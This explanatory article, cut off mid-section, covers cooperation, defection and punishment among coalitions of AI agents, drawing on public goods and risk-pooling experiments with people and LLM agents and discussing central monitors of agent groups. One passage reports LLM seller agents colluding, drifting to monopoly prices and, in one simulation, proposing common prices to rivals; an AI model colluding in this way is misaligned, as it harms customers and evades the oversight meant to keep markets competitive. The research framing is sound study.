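# Cooperation and sanctioning among coalitions of AI agents under central monitoring

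## What do coalition, defection and central monitoring mean for AI agents?

Research on cooperation among AI agents combines computer science and experimental economics. An AI agent is a program that acts over several steps towards a goal, with a memory and a set of actions it can take. Most agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text that writes its output piece by piece. Agents that share a task or resource can gain by pooling losses, dividing work or keeping to an agreed limit. Each agent can also gain, often more, by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Researchers study when groups hold together despite this incentive, and what changes when other members, or a central monitor that watches the whole group from outside, punish those that break the agreement. Most of the evidence comes from small games that economists first designed for people.

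The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the existing definitions nebulous and decline to choose among them in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products on the market. They include a product if it works with little human oversight, pursues broad objectives by breaking them into steps, handles loosely specified tasks, and can change something in the world, which in practice means write access to a computer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives a similar list and adds that pursuing a long-term goal depends on memory, since a model can read only so much text at once and needs some way to carry over what doesn't fit.

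The agents in most cooperation experiments would not qualify for that catalogue. They may only be able to choose a number from 0 to 20 or one of two words, and their choices have no effect outside the game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses "agent" as game theorists do, for anything that selects actions according to a strategy. Results from these games may therefore not carry over to a product that sends emails and spends money.

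A coalition is a group of agents that act together or share gains and losses, whether or not anything binds them to do so. The experiments in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) use groups of three because that is the smallest size at which coalition-like behaviour can arise, with two members siding with each other and leaving out the third. Some researchers use the word for a group's make-up, regardless of how its members behave. For example, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) has a "coalition" condition in which the four players are two pairs of models, each pair from one model family.

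Defection means taking the benefit of a joint arrangement while withholding one's own part. Agents face a social dilemma when each does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Willis and colleagues give an example close to how AI assistants are used today. Many assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that limits its traffic. Each assistant can send requests as fast as it can or hold back, and if too many go fast, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no channel for agreeing on a norm, and each may be serving its own user well. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when competing crawlers gathering training data for LLMs overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them offline.

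### The public goods game

The public goods game reduces this conflict to arithmetic. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and chooses a contribution *c* to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *m* and divides the result equally among all players, whoever paid in. Player *i* therefore ends the round with

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + (m ÷ n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

that is, the part of the endowment it kept plus an equal share of the enlarged pot. The game is a dilemma when *m* is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*, as Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, an experiment with LLM agents. Above 1, every contribution makes the group richer. Below *n*, the contributor gets back less than it put in.

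Much of the work on LLMs uses numbers from experiments with people. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put subjects in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens a round. (These tokens are units of play money, not the pieces of text an LLM processes.) Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group as a whole received 1.6 times what was contributed. The contributor got only 0.4 back and so lost 0.6 whatever the others did, which made contributing nothing a dominant strategy.

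If each player contributes either everything or nothing, there are five possible outcomes:

| Players who contribute 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

When all four contribute, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player gets 32. If one keeps its 20 tokens, the remaining 60 grow to 96, and every player, including the free-rider, receives 24. The free-rider then has 44 and the others 24. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) work through the same figures in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of German students who played this game. Defecting earns the free-rider 12 tokens more than contributing would have, and leaves the other three with 8 fewer each. A group that has stopped cooperating finds it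 hard to start again because, as the bottom rows of the table show, a player who contributes alone falls from 20 tokens to 8.

Repeating the game does not by itself remove the dilemma. If everyone knows that round ten is the last, a player who cares only about its own earnings defects in round ten. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so the player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter took this as the prediction of standard theory and built their experiment to test it.

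### Punishment and second-order free-riding

Now suppose that each round has a second stage, in which the players see what everyone contributed and any of them may spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. Madmoun and Lahlou gave their LLM agents this option. The other members must spend four tokens between them to cancel the free-rider's gain of 12. That reduces the free-rider's total from 44 to 32, which is what it would have had by contributing. If they spend a fifth token, the free-rider ends up with less than if it had contributed.

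The problem is who spends the four tokens. A member that pays for all of them ends the round with 20, the same as if nobody had contributed, while the other two contributors still have 24. If the punishment works and the free-rider contributes in the next round, all three move from 24 to 32, whether or not they paid. Each member would therefore rather the others paid, but if all of them wait, nobody pays and the free-rider keeps its 44. Economists call it second-order free-riding when a member contributes to the pot but leaves the cost of punishing defectors to others. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) notes that "the sanctioning apparatus is a public good too", open to exploitation like a forest or a grazing ground. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, accordingly treat punishing as a second-order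 form of cooperation.

Punishing a free-rider can benefit the punisher over the whole game. If several rounds remain, a member that spends four tokens to secure 8 more in every later round comes out ahead, even if it bears the whole expense alone. In the final round, or in a group that dissolves after each round, it simply loses the four tokens. The group takes longer to benefit, because punishment destroys 16 tokens (four spent, twelve taken) and a reformed free-rider adds only 12 a round to the total. The group therefore needs two rounds of good conduct to come out ahead.

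Experimenters also set the price of punishment, and they do so differently. In the 1999 experiment, each punishment point took ten per cent of the target's earnings, and points became more expensive as one member gave more of them to the same person. Three points would have taken 13.2 of the free-rider's 44 tokens, at a cost of 4 tokens to a single punisher but only 3 in total if three members gave one point each. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give their agents a separate budget of 20 tokens for punishments and rewards, and an agent keeps whatever it does not spend. Sanctions therefore still cost the agent tokens, but it need not spend what it earned from the pot. Because of these differences, the amounts of punishment in different experiments are not directly comparable.

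### Who observes, who decides, who pays, who carries it out

Enforcement involves four jobs: observing what the members did, deciding whether to impose a sanction (a fine, a suspension, removal from the group), paying for it, and carrying it out. Under peer enforcement, the members do all four. Under central monitoring, a single authority outside the group observes every member and imposes the sanctions. The authority or its funder pays for them, so members cannot leave the cost of punishment to one another.

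The case for central punishment presupposes a legitimate authority, as Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) point out in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*. A company that runs all the agents on its own servers can probably serve as that authority, since it can read their logs and switch them off. The assistants in the overloaded service example answer to different users and have no such authority unless somebody sets one up.

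Many real arrangements are mixed. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, compare peer enforcement with a "police" that the members fund. Under the peer rule, players saw the contributions first and could then pay €0.50 to fine a defector €1. Under the police rule, each taxpayer paid €0.50 before anyone knew whether there would be defectors, and each defector then lost €1 per taxpayer. Peer enforcement therefore costs nothing when nobody defects, while the police cost the same however many defectors they punish.

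Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, gave one leader in a group of six the power to punish. In one condition, each of the five followers could give the leader 20 tokens to spend on punishment; in the other, the money came from outside the group. The leader kept whatever it did not spend. For LLM agents, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes public goods games with managers, elections, and punishment that the experimenter can make more or less visible. Peer punishment can also become centralized without a formal rule. Diekmann and Przepiorka found that people tacitly left the punishing to the strongest member of the group.

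| Arrangement | Who observes | Who decides | Who pays | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer enforcement | All members | Each member for itself | The member that punishes | The same member |
| Member-funded police (Traulsen and colleagues) | The police | A fixed rule | Members, in advance | The police |
| Leader with support (Ozono and colleagues) | The leader | The leader | Followers who choose to | The leader |
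| Leader with outside funds (Ozono and colleagues) | The leader | The leader | An outside source | The leader |
| Central monitoring | An outside authority | The authority | The authority or its funder | The authority |

Observation can also be partial. In every round, Fehr and Gächter shuffled the order of the players on the screen, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents new identifiers. Punishers in these games can react to what somebody has just done but cannot track a repeat offender from one round to the next.

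### How an experiment with LLM agents works

An LLM has no memory between queries, so the researcher writes a program that records the game and prompts the model at each decision. The prompt contains the rules, the round number, what each player did before and a request for a decision. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, the model first writes out its reasoning and then gives its action as a number in a fixed format. The program extracts the number, calculates the payoffs, adds them to the record and builds the next prompt. Each player gets its own prompt, even when the same model plays all of them.

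Small choices in this loop affect what a result means. Madmoun and Lahlou instruct every agent that its sole objective is to maximise its personal score, so an agent that defects may just be following that instruction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately give no goal, so defection in their game is better evidence of a tendency in the model. Their seven agents play 15 rounds with a memory of their own last five, while the prompt in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* contains the group's full history. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the agents answer the punishment question in free text, and errors can arise when a parser turns the text into a number.

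LLM output is partly random, so a single game proves little and researchers repeat it. Madmoun and Lahlou planned 30 runs per condition and randomly assigned four models, all from 2024, to the player positions. Because the runs reuse the same models, they aren't equivalent to 30 different groups of people. They show how consistently those models behave under that prompt, but not what another model or wording would produce.

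Willis and colleagues ask a model once for a strategy in plain language, instead of querying it every round. The same model translates the strategy into code, which then plays the game. This makes groups of up to 256 practical and lets a developer read a strategy before using it, but the strategy cannot respond to a situation its code does not cover.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning differ from LLM agents, although the literature uses the same name for both. A reinforcement learning agent typically starts with no knowledge of the game and plays it thousands of times, while an algorithm makes it more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Its final behavior is therefore a product of the payoffs. In the experiments described here, playing the game does not change the LLM itself. The tokens it wins are words in a prompt, and it adapts only if the record in the prompt leads it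 to answer differently. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make an LLM, but with other aims, such as producing answers that human raters prefer.

An LLM may cooperate for reasons unconnected with the payoffs. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report that OpenAI's GPT-4o was highly cooperative in several two-player games and that its choices were strikingly insensitive to the payoffs. These games are famous and presumably described in the training text, so a model may repeat a textbook answer that a person would have to work out. Chen, Hansen and Lu also report that further training on a few hundred worked examples moved the model towards either self-interested or moral choices.

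### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

The public goods game counts only the players' payoffs, so what it treats as cooperation can harm outsiders. A cartel, for example, is a coalition whose members keep prices high together, although each could gain by undercutting the rest, and customers pay more as a result. LLM agents can collude in this way too. Chen and colleagues describe two GPT-4o sellers that drifted to the monopoly price without communicating. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a business simulation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a separate danger from conflict and failures to coordinate.

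Sanctions can sustain a coalition or help break it. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* cites theoretical models in which punishment can stabilise any norm a group has, including one that wastes its members' money. Cartel members sustain their coalition by punishing a seller that cuts its price. A competition authority tries to break the coalition by fining the sellers for keeping the price up, and from its point of view the defecting seller behaved well.

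## How do people share risk and punish defectors?

*Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr, 2003) cites an estimate that more than four fifths of the world's population had no formal insurance against a loss of income. Many of these people insure one another instead. A family whose harvest fails gets help from neighbours whose harvest did not, and returns the help when it has a better year. Economists call this risk pooling. It is a social dilemma, because a neighbour with a good harvest does better that year by keeping all of it. An experiment in 23 Zimbabwean villages in 2001 tested such agreements. It is a close human counterpart to a coalition of AI agents that pool their losses, because the participants chose their own partners and, in some villages, could break their agreements.

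### The Zimbabwean experiment

In the experiment reported in *Who Shares Risk with Whom under Different Enforcement Mechanisms?* (Barr, Dekker and Fafchamps, 2011), each household in a village could send one adult. On the first day, each participant privately chose one of six gambles and then guessed which of the researcher's hands held a blue counter, as in a game that Zimbabwean children play. A right guess won the gamble's higher amount.

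| Gamble | Right guess (Z$) | Wrong guess (Z$) | Average (Z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 190 | 90 | 140 |
| 3 | 240 | 80 | 160 |
| 4 | 300 | 60 | 180 |
| 5 | 380 | 20 | 200 |
| 6 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

A day of casual farm work paid about Z$200, so the money mattered to the players. The researchers then told them that they would play again the next day. Until then, they could form groups of any size with anyone in the session, and each group would divide its combined winnings equally.

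Suppose everyone picks gamble 4. A person playing alone has a one in two chance of ending with only Z$60. That chance falls to one in four in a pair, because both would have to guess wrong, and to one in sixteen in a group of four. The average stays at Z$180. But a bigger group also gives a winner more reason to leave. Someone who has just won Z$300 can expect Z$240 from staying in a pair and only Z$210 from staying in a group of four, provided the others stay too.

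The researchers randomly assigned one of three rules to each village that could form groups:

- External enforcement: the experimenter pooled and divided the winnings, and nobody could leave a group after joining it.
- Secret exit: after seeing their own result, but not the others', members could privately leave, keep their winnings and give up their share of everyone else's.
- Public exit: members could leave on the same terms, but had to confirm it in front of the whole session.

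The experimenter imposed no fine under public exit, so any sanction had to come from the neighbours afterwards, through shaming or a refusal to help next time. Under secret exit, the neighbours had little evidence to identify a defector. In a pair, a defector could always claim to have chosen the same gamble as the partner and had the same luck. In a larger group, the others might work out that somebody had left, but not who.

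### Public defection and the willingness to join

Barr analysed results from all 23 villages. Of the 678 participants, 642 played on the second day, including 86 in three comparison villages where nobody could form a group.

| | External enforcement | Secret exit | Public exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Participants on day two | 216 | 157 | 183 |
| Joined a group | 69% | 41% | 36% |
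| Largest group | 12 | 10 | 5 at most |
| Winners who left their group | – | 7 of 32 | 1 of 34 |

External enforcement led more people to join groups and led members to take bigger risks, because insurance let them choose gambles with higher average payoffs. Over a quarter of participants under this rule chose one of the two riskiest gambles, compared with 10 to 13 per cent under the other rules.

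Making exit public did not increase pooling, which surprised Barr, who had expected more where defectors could not hide. Publicity did deter exit, since only one winner in 34 left. But slightly fewer people joined groups than under secret exit (36 against 41 per cent), and those who joined formed significantly smaller groups. The difference in joining is too small to be strong evidence on its own, but it almost exactly offset the drop in exits. Under secret exit, 57 of 157 participants shared their winnings to the end, and under public exit 65 of 183 did, which is 36 per cent in both cases.

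Barr suggests that people may avoid a group whose members can see who defects because they don't trust themselves. Someone who expects to be tempted to defect after a large win, and to regret the shame afterwards, can avoid both by playing alone. People may also want to avoid quarrels. If a neighbour publicly breaks an agreement, the victim has to react or put up with it, but if defection is secret, the victim can give the neighbour the benefit of the doubt. *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (Barr and Genicot, 2008) offers two corresponding explanations, that people's preferences are inconsistent over time or that social sanctions burden the people who inflict them. The experiment can't distinguish between them.

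Barr also checked whether the groups in the game resembled real life. In five villages, she compared them with people's reports of whom they had helped and, separately, who had helped them. One of the two comparisons gave a match in four villages, with p-values from 0.053 to 0.099. This is modest support, since ten comparisons would on average produce one p-value below 0.1 by chance.

### Which pairs shared risk

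Barr and colleagues used the same experiment to study who chose to group with whom. They kept the 382 people from the 14 villages with complete records of income, family ties, religion and membership of local organisations. People could only join others from their own village, so there were 10,470 possible pairs. Only 7 per cent of these pairs ended up in the same group. The share was 12 per cent under external enforcement, 8 per cent under secret exit and 2 per cent under public exit.

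Their method, dyadic regression, treats each pair as one observation and estimates the probability that its two members joined the same group:

P(same group) = Λ(β₀ + β₁T + β₂dᵢⱼ + β₃(T × dᵢⱼ) + β₄|zᵢ − zⱼ| + β₅(zᵢ + zⱼ))

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *T* is the rule in the village, *d* is the ties between persons *i* and *j*, and *z* is personal traits such as sex, age and wealth. A negative β₄ means that people who differ in a trait tend not to group together. β₃, the coefficient needed to answer the paper's question, measures how much the effect of a tie changes from one rule to another. Each person appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the standard errors allow for this.

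The next table converts the estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the tie doubles the odds of two people joining the same group, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. The figures come from the version of the model that also allows for general differences between villages.

| Tie | External enforcement | Secret exit | Public exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economic organisation in common | 1.14 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
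| Same religious group | 1.06 | 1.49 | 3.12 |
| Related by marriage | 0.86 | 0.55 | 2.56 |
| Related by blood | 1.43 | 1.04 | 4.89 |

Sex was the most consistent influence on who shared risk with whom. The odds for a man and a woman were about one seventh of those for two people of the same sex, in a model that assumes this effect is the same under every rule. Similar age, schooling, income or wealth made little or no difference. People also did not seek out partners with similar attitudes to risk, although theory predicts they would when everyone must share equally.

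The economic organisations included savings and loan groups, funeral societies and irrigation schemes. Fellow members were somewhat more likely than other pairs to pool risk under external enforcement, but not under public exit. Without the village adjustment, they were less likely than other pairs to group together under public exit. Shared religion had almost no effect under external enforcement but tripled the odds of grouping together under public exit. Marriage ties followed the same pattern. The change between external enforcement and public exit is significant at the 5 per cent level for religion, but only at the 10 per cent level for marriage and the organisations. Because so few pairs grouped together under public exit, tripling the odds adds only a few percentage points to the probability.

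Barr and colleagues explain the difference by whether a relationship could survive a public defection. Villagers depend on funeral societies and livestock cooperatives, but members can leave, expel one another or split the organisation, so two members who fall out over a gamble risk losing something valuable. In-laws remain in-laws, with all their mutual obligations, however angry they are. People of the same faith may also have a basis for reconciliation. On this account, a tie supports enforcement if it makes defection painful but is likely to survive it.

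This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers inferred which ties were valuable or fragile from ethnographic knowledge instead of measuring either property. They also formed the relevant predictions after an earlier analysis of the same data had shown that public exit discouraged grouping. Villages differed greatly in how many organisations their people shared, and with only 14 villages it is hard to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the rule. The data do not record friendship and include few blood relatives. The reported findings also changed between versions. *Risk Sharing Relations and Enforcement Mechanisms* (Barr, Dekker and Fafchamps, 2008) included similar age and blood ties among the factors that bring people together, while the abstract of the journal article, *Who shares risk with whom under different enforcement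 mechanisms?* (2012), mentions only sex and economic organisations as general influences.

Nobody observed the social sanctions directly. They are inferred from people behaving as if they feared them. Only four people in the 14 villages defected, which is too few to study. The only one who defected publicly was a visitor, who took a bus back to town a few hours later.

Risk can also increase cooperation when people cannot pool it. In *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* (Vesely and Wengström, 2025), 160 participants played a public goods game in fixed groups of four. In the risky versions, participants had a one-in-four chance of having all their earnings quadrupled and otherwise earned nothing. Some groups drew separately for each member, so a lucky member's contribution supported the unlucky ones. In other groups, one draw applied to everyone, which made pooling impossible.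 Contributions in both risky versions were about three tokens out of 20 higher than in the ordinary game, and did not differ significantly between the two. If AI agents cooperate more under risk, an experimenter therefore needs to test a version with one shared draw before concluding that the agents are insuring one another.

### Punishment by peers

The Zimbabwean players could not fine anyone inside the game. Players in public goods experiments often can, and they do so even when they gain nothing by it. Fehr and Gächter found that players punished free-riders more heavily the further the free-riders fell below the group's standard. The journal version, *Cooperation and Punishment*, reports 18 groups whose members changed every round and 10 that stayed together, each playing ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Punishment in the changing groups is hard to explain as an investment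 in others' future cooperation, because the punisher's group changed in the next round.

Fehr and Gächter ran a stricter second experiment, published in 2002, in which no two players met twice. Each token spent on punishment now removed three from the target. In the last round, roughly three quarters of the players contributed 15 or more of their 20 tokens when punishment was allowed, and roughly three quarters contributed five or fewer when it was not. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook figure based on these data, shows the gap in contributions widening from trial to trial. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders.

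People do not necessarily want a system of sanctions at first. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 students choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group without sanctions and one whose members could punish or reward each other. About a third initially chose the group with sanctions. By the end more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing. The students could see what both groups earned, so some may have moved just to earn more. But newcomers also began to punish, which we would not expect if they were only copying the best earners, since punishing used up their own tokens.

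Peer punishment can also fall on people who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that average contributions with punishment ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Much of the difference came from antisocial punishment, in which players punish someone who contributed as much as they did or more. In the earlier example, three contributors end the round with 24 tokens each and the free-rider with 44. If the free-rider spends one token to punish a contributor, that contributor drops to 21, about what they would have had if nobody had contributed, and so has a reason to stop contributing. Revenge is a likely motive, since a free-rider who has been fined can guess that a high contributor did it. Antisocial punishment was more common in cities where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging and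 trusted the law less, although a correlation across 16 cities cannot show which came first.

According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, Egas and Riedl found that how punishment works depends largely on the ratio between what the punisher pays and what the punished player loses. An experiment in which spending one token removes three is therefore weak evidence about a setting where the two amounts are equal.

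Some groups sustain cooperation without sanctions. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds of a contribution game in fixed, anonymous groups of five. The groups separated early into high and low contributors and mostly stayed that way, rather than all declining. A group very probably finished high if about 60 per cent of its players contributed above the norm in the first rounds. People with more friends in the village also contributed more. A comparison of enforcement rules has to test each rule on many groups, because a single group's success may be due to a good start rather than the rule.

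### Paying a common punisher in advance

Traulsen and colleagues compared peer enforcement with member-funded police, an example of what economists call pool punishment. Because members pay for the police in advance, the second-order problem becomes getting them to pay the tax rather than getting them to punish. Most people in the experiment chose the police when sanctions also applied to those who contributed but did not help pay for punishment.

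This condition matters because, if the police fine only defectors, a contributor who skips the tax saves €0.50 and loses nothing. If the police also fine contributors who skip the tax, at €1 for every taxpayer, skipping it costs more than it saves once one other member pays. With four other taxpayers, the fine is €4. No taxpayer can then gain by stopping alone, and Traulsen and colleagues describe the taxpayers as trapping one another.

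Sigmund and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a mathematical model in which players copy those who earn more. Peer punishers prevailed unless contributors who didn't pay for punishment were also fined, in which case pool punishers prevailed. Pool punishment was more stable but less efficient, because its tax was permanent. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that pool punishment rarely emerges in models of very large populations. In their own model, it can emerge if a matching fund first rewards cooperation, including contributions to the punishment pool. These models assume that successful strategies spread by imitation, so they apply to AI agents only if developers or users replace poor performers with copies of good ones.

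### Who appoints the punisher

When one party has the power to punish, members' behaviour may depend on how that party got it. Baldassarri and Grossman tested this in Uganda with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. As Papamichalis and colleagues recount, groups with elected monitors contributed more than groups whose monitors the researchers had chosen at random, although both kinds of monitor could impose sanctions. The usual interpretation is that people obey an authority more readily if they consider it legitimate. But an election may also select monitors who are more respected or better at the job, and the difference in contributions alone can't separate this from the effect of having voted.

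The monitor's behaviour also affects cooperation. Papamichalis and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kosfeld and Rustagi in which leaders had the power to punish. Cooperation improved when leaders punished fairly and efficiently, but antisocial punishment undermined it. If a central monitor punishes badly, it affects every member, and there are no peers to correct it.

### Predictions for AI agents

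If AI agents respond as these people did, more of them should join a risk pool when an outside authority makes the agreement binding than when they can leave, and they should then accept riskier tasks with higher average returns. Making defection public should reduce it among agents that join, but may also keep others from joining, depending on what they stand to lose. An agent that will never meet its partners again has no continuing relationship to protect, so publicity should neither deter it from joining nor do much to keep it from defecting. Agents with a lasting memory and a continuing business relationship should be more cautious about joining. Experimenters can test this by varying what agents stand to lose, but only if the agents may refuse to join. In Zimbabwe, a design that assigned everyone to a group would have recorded the drop from seven defectors to one but missed the people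 who stayed out.

If the result for religion carries over to AI agents, a shared label should matter most where reputation is the only sanction. The result for sex suggests instead that similarity attracts partners under any rule. Testing these conflicting predictions requires comparing the same labels under several rules and separately measuring whether the tie between partners would survive a defection.

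Peer punishment should raise contributions when punishers give up little to punish and they target low contributors. Researchers should report who punished whom as well as the total amount of punishment, since the same total can support or destroy cooperation, depending on who is punished. Without anger, agents may punish less than people do in a final round, when punishing can no longer increase their later earnings.

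A monitor that depends on voluntary payments will probably fail unless it also sanctions those who do not pay. A researcher could test whether the monitor's perceived legitimacy affects contributions by telling some agents that they had elected it and others that a lottery had picked it, while having the same program issue identical fines to both groups. This would remove the ambiguity of the Ugandan comparison, because the monitor itself would not differ. If both groups contributed equally, the agents would be responding to the fines alone.

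## Do AI agents form coalitions that hold?

Game theorists model free choice of partners, such as the Zimbabwean villagers had, as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. A division of the agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone while everyone else stays put. This definition assumes that an agent can join a group without its members' consent.

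Some hedonic games have no stable division of agents into groups. Suppose three agents answer questions in groups. Agent A can answer every question, B four in ten and C three in ten. A group's score is the fraction of questions its best member can answer, minus a penalty of 0.15 for an agent alone, 0.37 for a pair and 0.63 for all three. The members divide the score equally.

| Division | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who wants to move |
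|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | B and C, to join A (0.32) |
| A with B, C alone | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.15 | A, to be alone |
| A with C, B alone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.32 | A, to be alone |
| B with C, A alone | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | B and C, to join A |
| All together | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | All three, to be alone |

In a case with three agents, A, B and C, A leaves any group it is in because the others add nothing to what it can do and take a share of the gains. B and C then want to join A again, so the agents never stop regrouping. If A could turn newcomers away, all three would end up alone, since B and C do worse as a pair than apart. Whether a coalition holds therefore depends on the rules for entry as well as on what the agents want.

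### Six agents choosing their groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, applied this theory to LLM agents. The costs in the example are theirs, and it extends a two-agent case in their appendix. They used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. Each agent has a capability profile, with scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, which the researchers estimated from 100 test questions per skill. A group of *k* agents has the value

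v = (average of the group's best score in each skill) − 0.15 × k^1.3

and each member's payoff is v ÷ k. The best scores count because one expert per skill is enough. The cost rises faster than the number of members, so large groups have to bring in much more skill to be worthwhile.

In each episode, the agents received one question and a starting division into groups. They took turns deciding whether to move, and at most one agent moved per round. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers' own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, takes an agent through five steps when it compares its group with another. The agent lists the members' capabilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each group would perform, assesses the cost of coordination, and states a preference.

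Guo and colleagues judged whether a final division was stable by asking every agent about every alternative group three times and taking the majority answer. They ran 400 episodes for each method.

| Method | Stable divisions | Agreement between repeated answers | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Each agent takes the best immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
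| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority of several reasoning chains | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The share of stable divisions fell as the number of agents grew, from 82 per cent with four agents to 57 per cent with ten. The groups of ten needed 28 rounds on average, close to the limit of 30, so some may have run out of time. When all six agents ran on Claude, 81 per cent of divisions were stable, more than with mixed models, but the mixed groups answered more questions correctly.

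The paper also proves that a stable division exists, and that agents will find it, if three conditions hold. Any two groups an agent compares must be worth either the same to it or clearly different amounts. A more capable agent must never be worth less to a group than a less capable one. Every move that benefits the mover must also raise the total value of all the groups. In the three-agent example, B breaks this last condition because it gains 0.07 by joining A, but the total falls from 1.25 to 0.78. When the condition holds, each move raises the total, which cannot rise forever, so the moves must stop, and they can only stop at a stable division.

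The proof also requires agents to judge payoffs with an error of less than half the smallest payoff difference between two groups. Guo and colleagues put that difference at about 0.08, so the error must stay below about 0.04. They measured errors of 0.14 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama, and acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover these models. The true limit may be even lower, because the published scores and formula imply that one of the GPT-4 agents would earn only 0.005 more by pairing with one Claude agent than with the other.

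For agents that err, they offer a second result, a lower limit on the probability of reaching a stable division. It depends mainly on whether an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The researchers count about five difficult decisions per episode, which agents repeat with probability 0.86, and ten easy ones, which they repeat with probability 0.98. They then multiply by 0.90, the share of episodes with consistent decisions that ended in a stable division:

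0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The observed rate of 73 per cent is above this limit, but so are the rates for a direct question and for step-by-step reasoning, so passing it is a weak test. The 0.90 also comes from the experiment. With 0.38, the value the theory guarantees, the limit falls to about 14 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stability than accuracy does, but their data cannot separate the two effects, because consistency and accuracy rose almost in step across the methods.

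A more basic problem is that the experiment's stability results conflict with the published formula. Under that formula, the best pair is a GPT-4 agent and a Claude agent, who would get 0.19 each, compared with 0.57 and 0.55 alone. Each of the six agents earns more than 0.5 alone and less than 0.2 in any group, and a group of four or more has a negative value. The only Nash-stable division is therefore the one in which every agent stays alone. Yet groups in the experiment averaged 2.1 members, and most of the divisions counted as stable.

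The gap between 0.5 and 0.2 is larger than any of the measured errors, so these agents should have noticed it if they were judging by the formula. They were more likely judging by something else, such as a general belief that complementary skills make a good team. That belief may have been right for the questions themselves, since the mixed groups were fairly accurate. The 73 per cent is best read as the share of episodes in which no agent said it wanted to move. Even random groups passed this test more than a quarter of the time.

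We can therefore learn little about these agents from a guarantee that assumes accurate reasoning. A designer could still use the guarantee by making the differences between groups larger or by calculating the payoffs for the agents. But six agents can be divided into groups in only 203 ways, and a program given the payoffs could check them all without an LLM. The agents' own judgement is most useful when nobody can calculate the payoffs, and then nobody can check the guarantee's assumptions either.

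### Members that do not help

An agent can be content with its group and contribute nothing to it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help one another when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents, all running on the same model, played 20 rounds. Each agent started with some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. A public directory listed which agents held which pieces.

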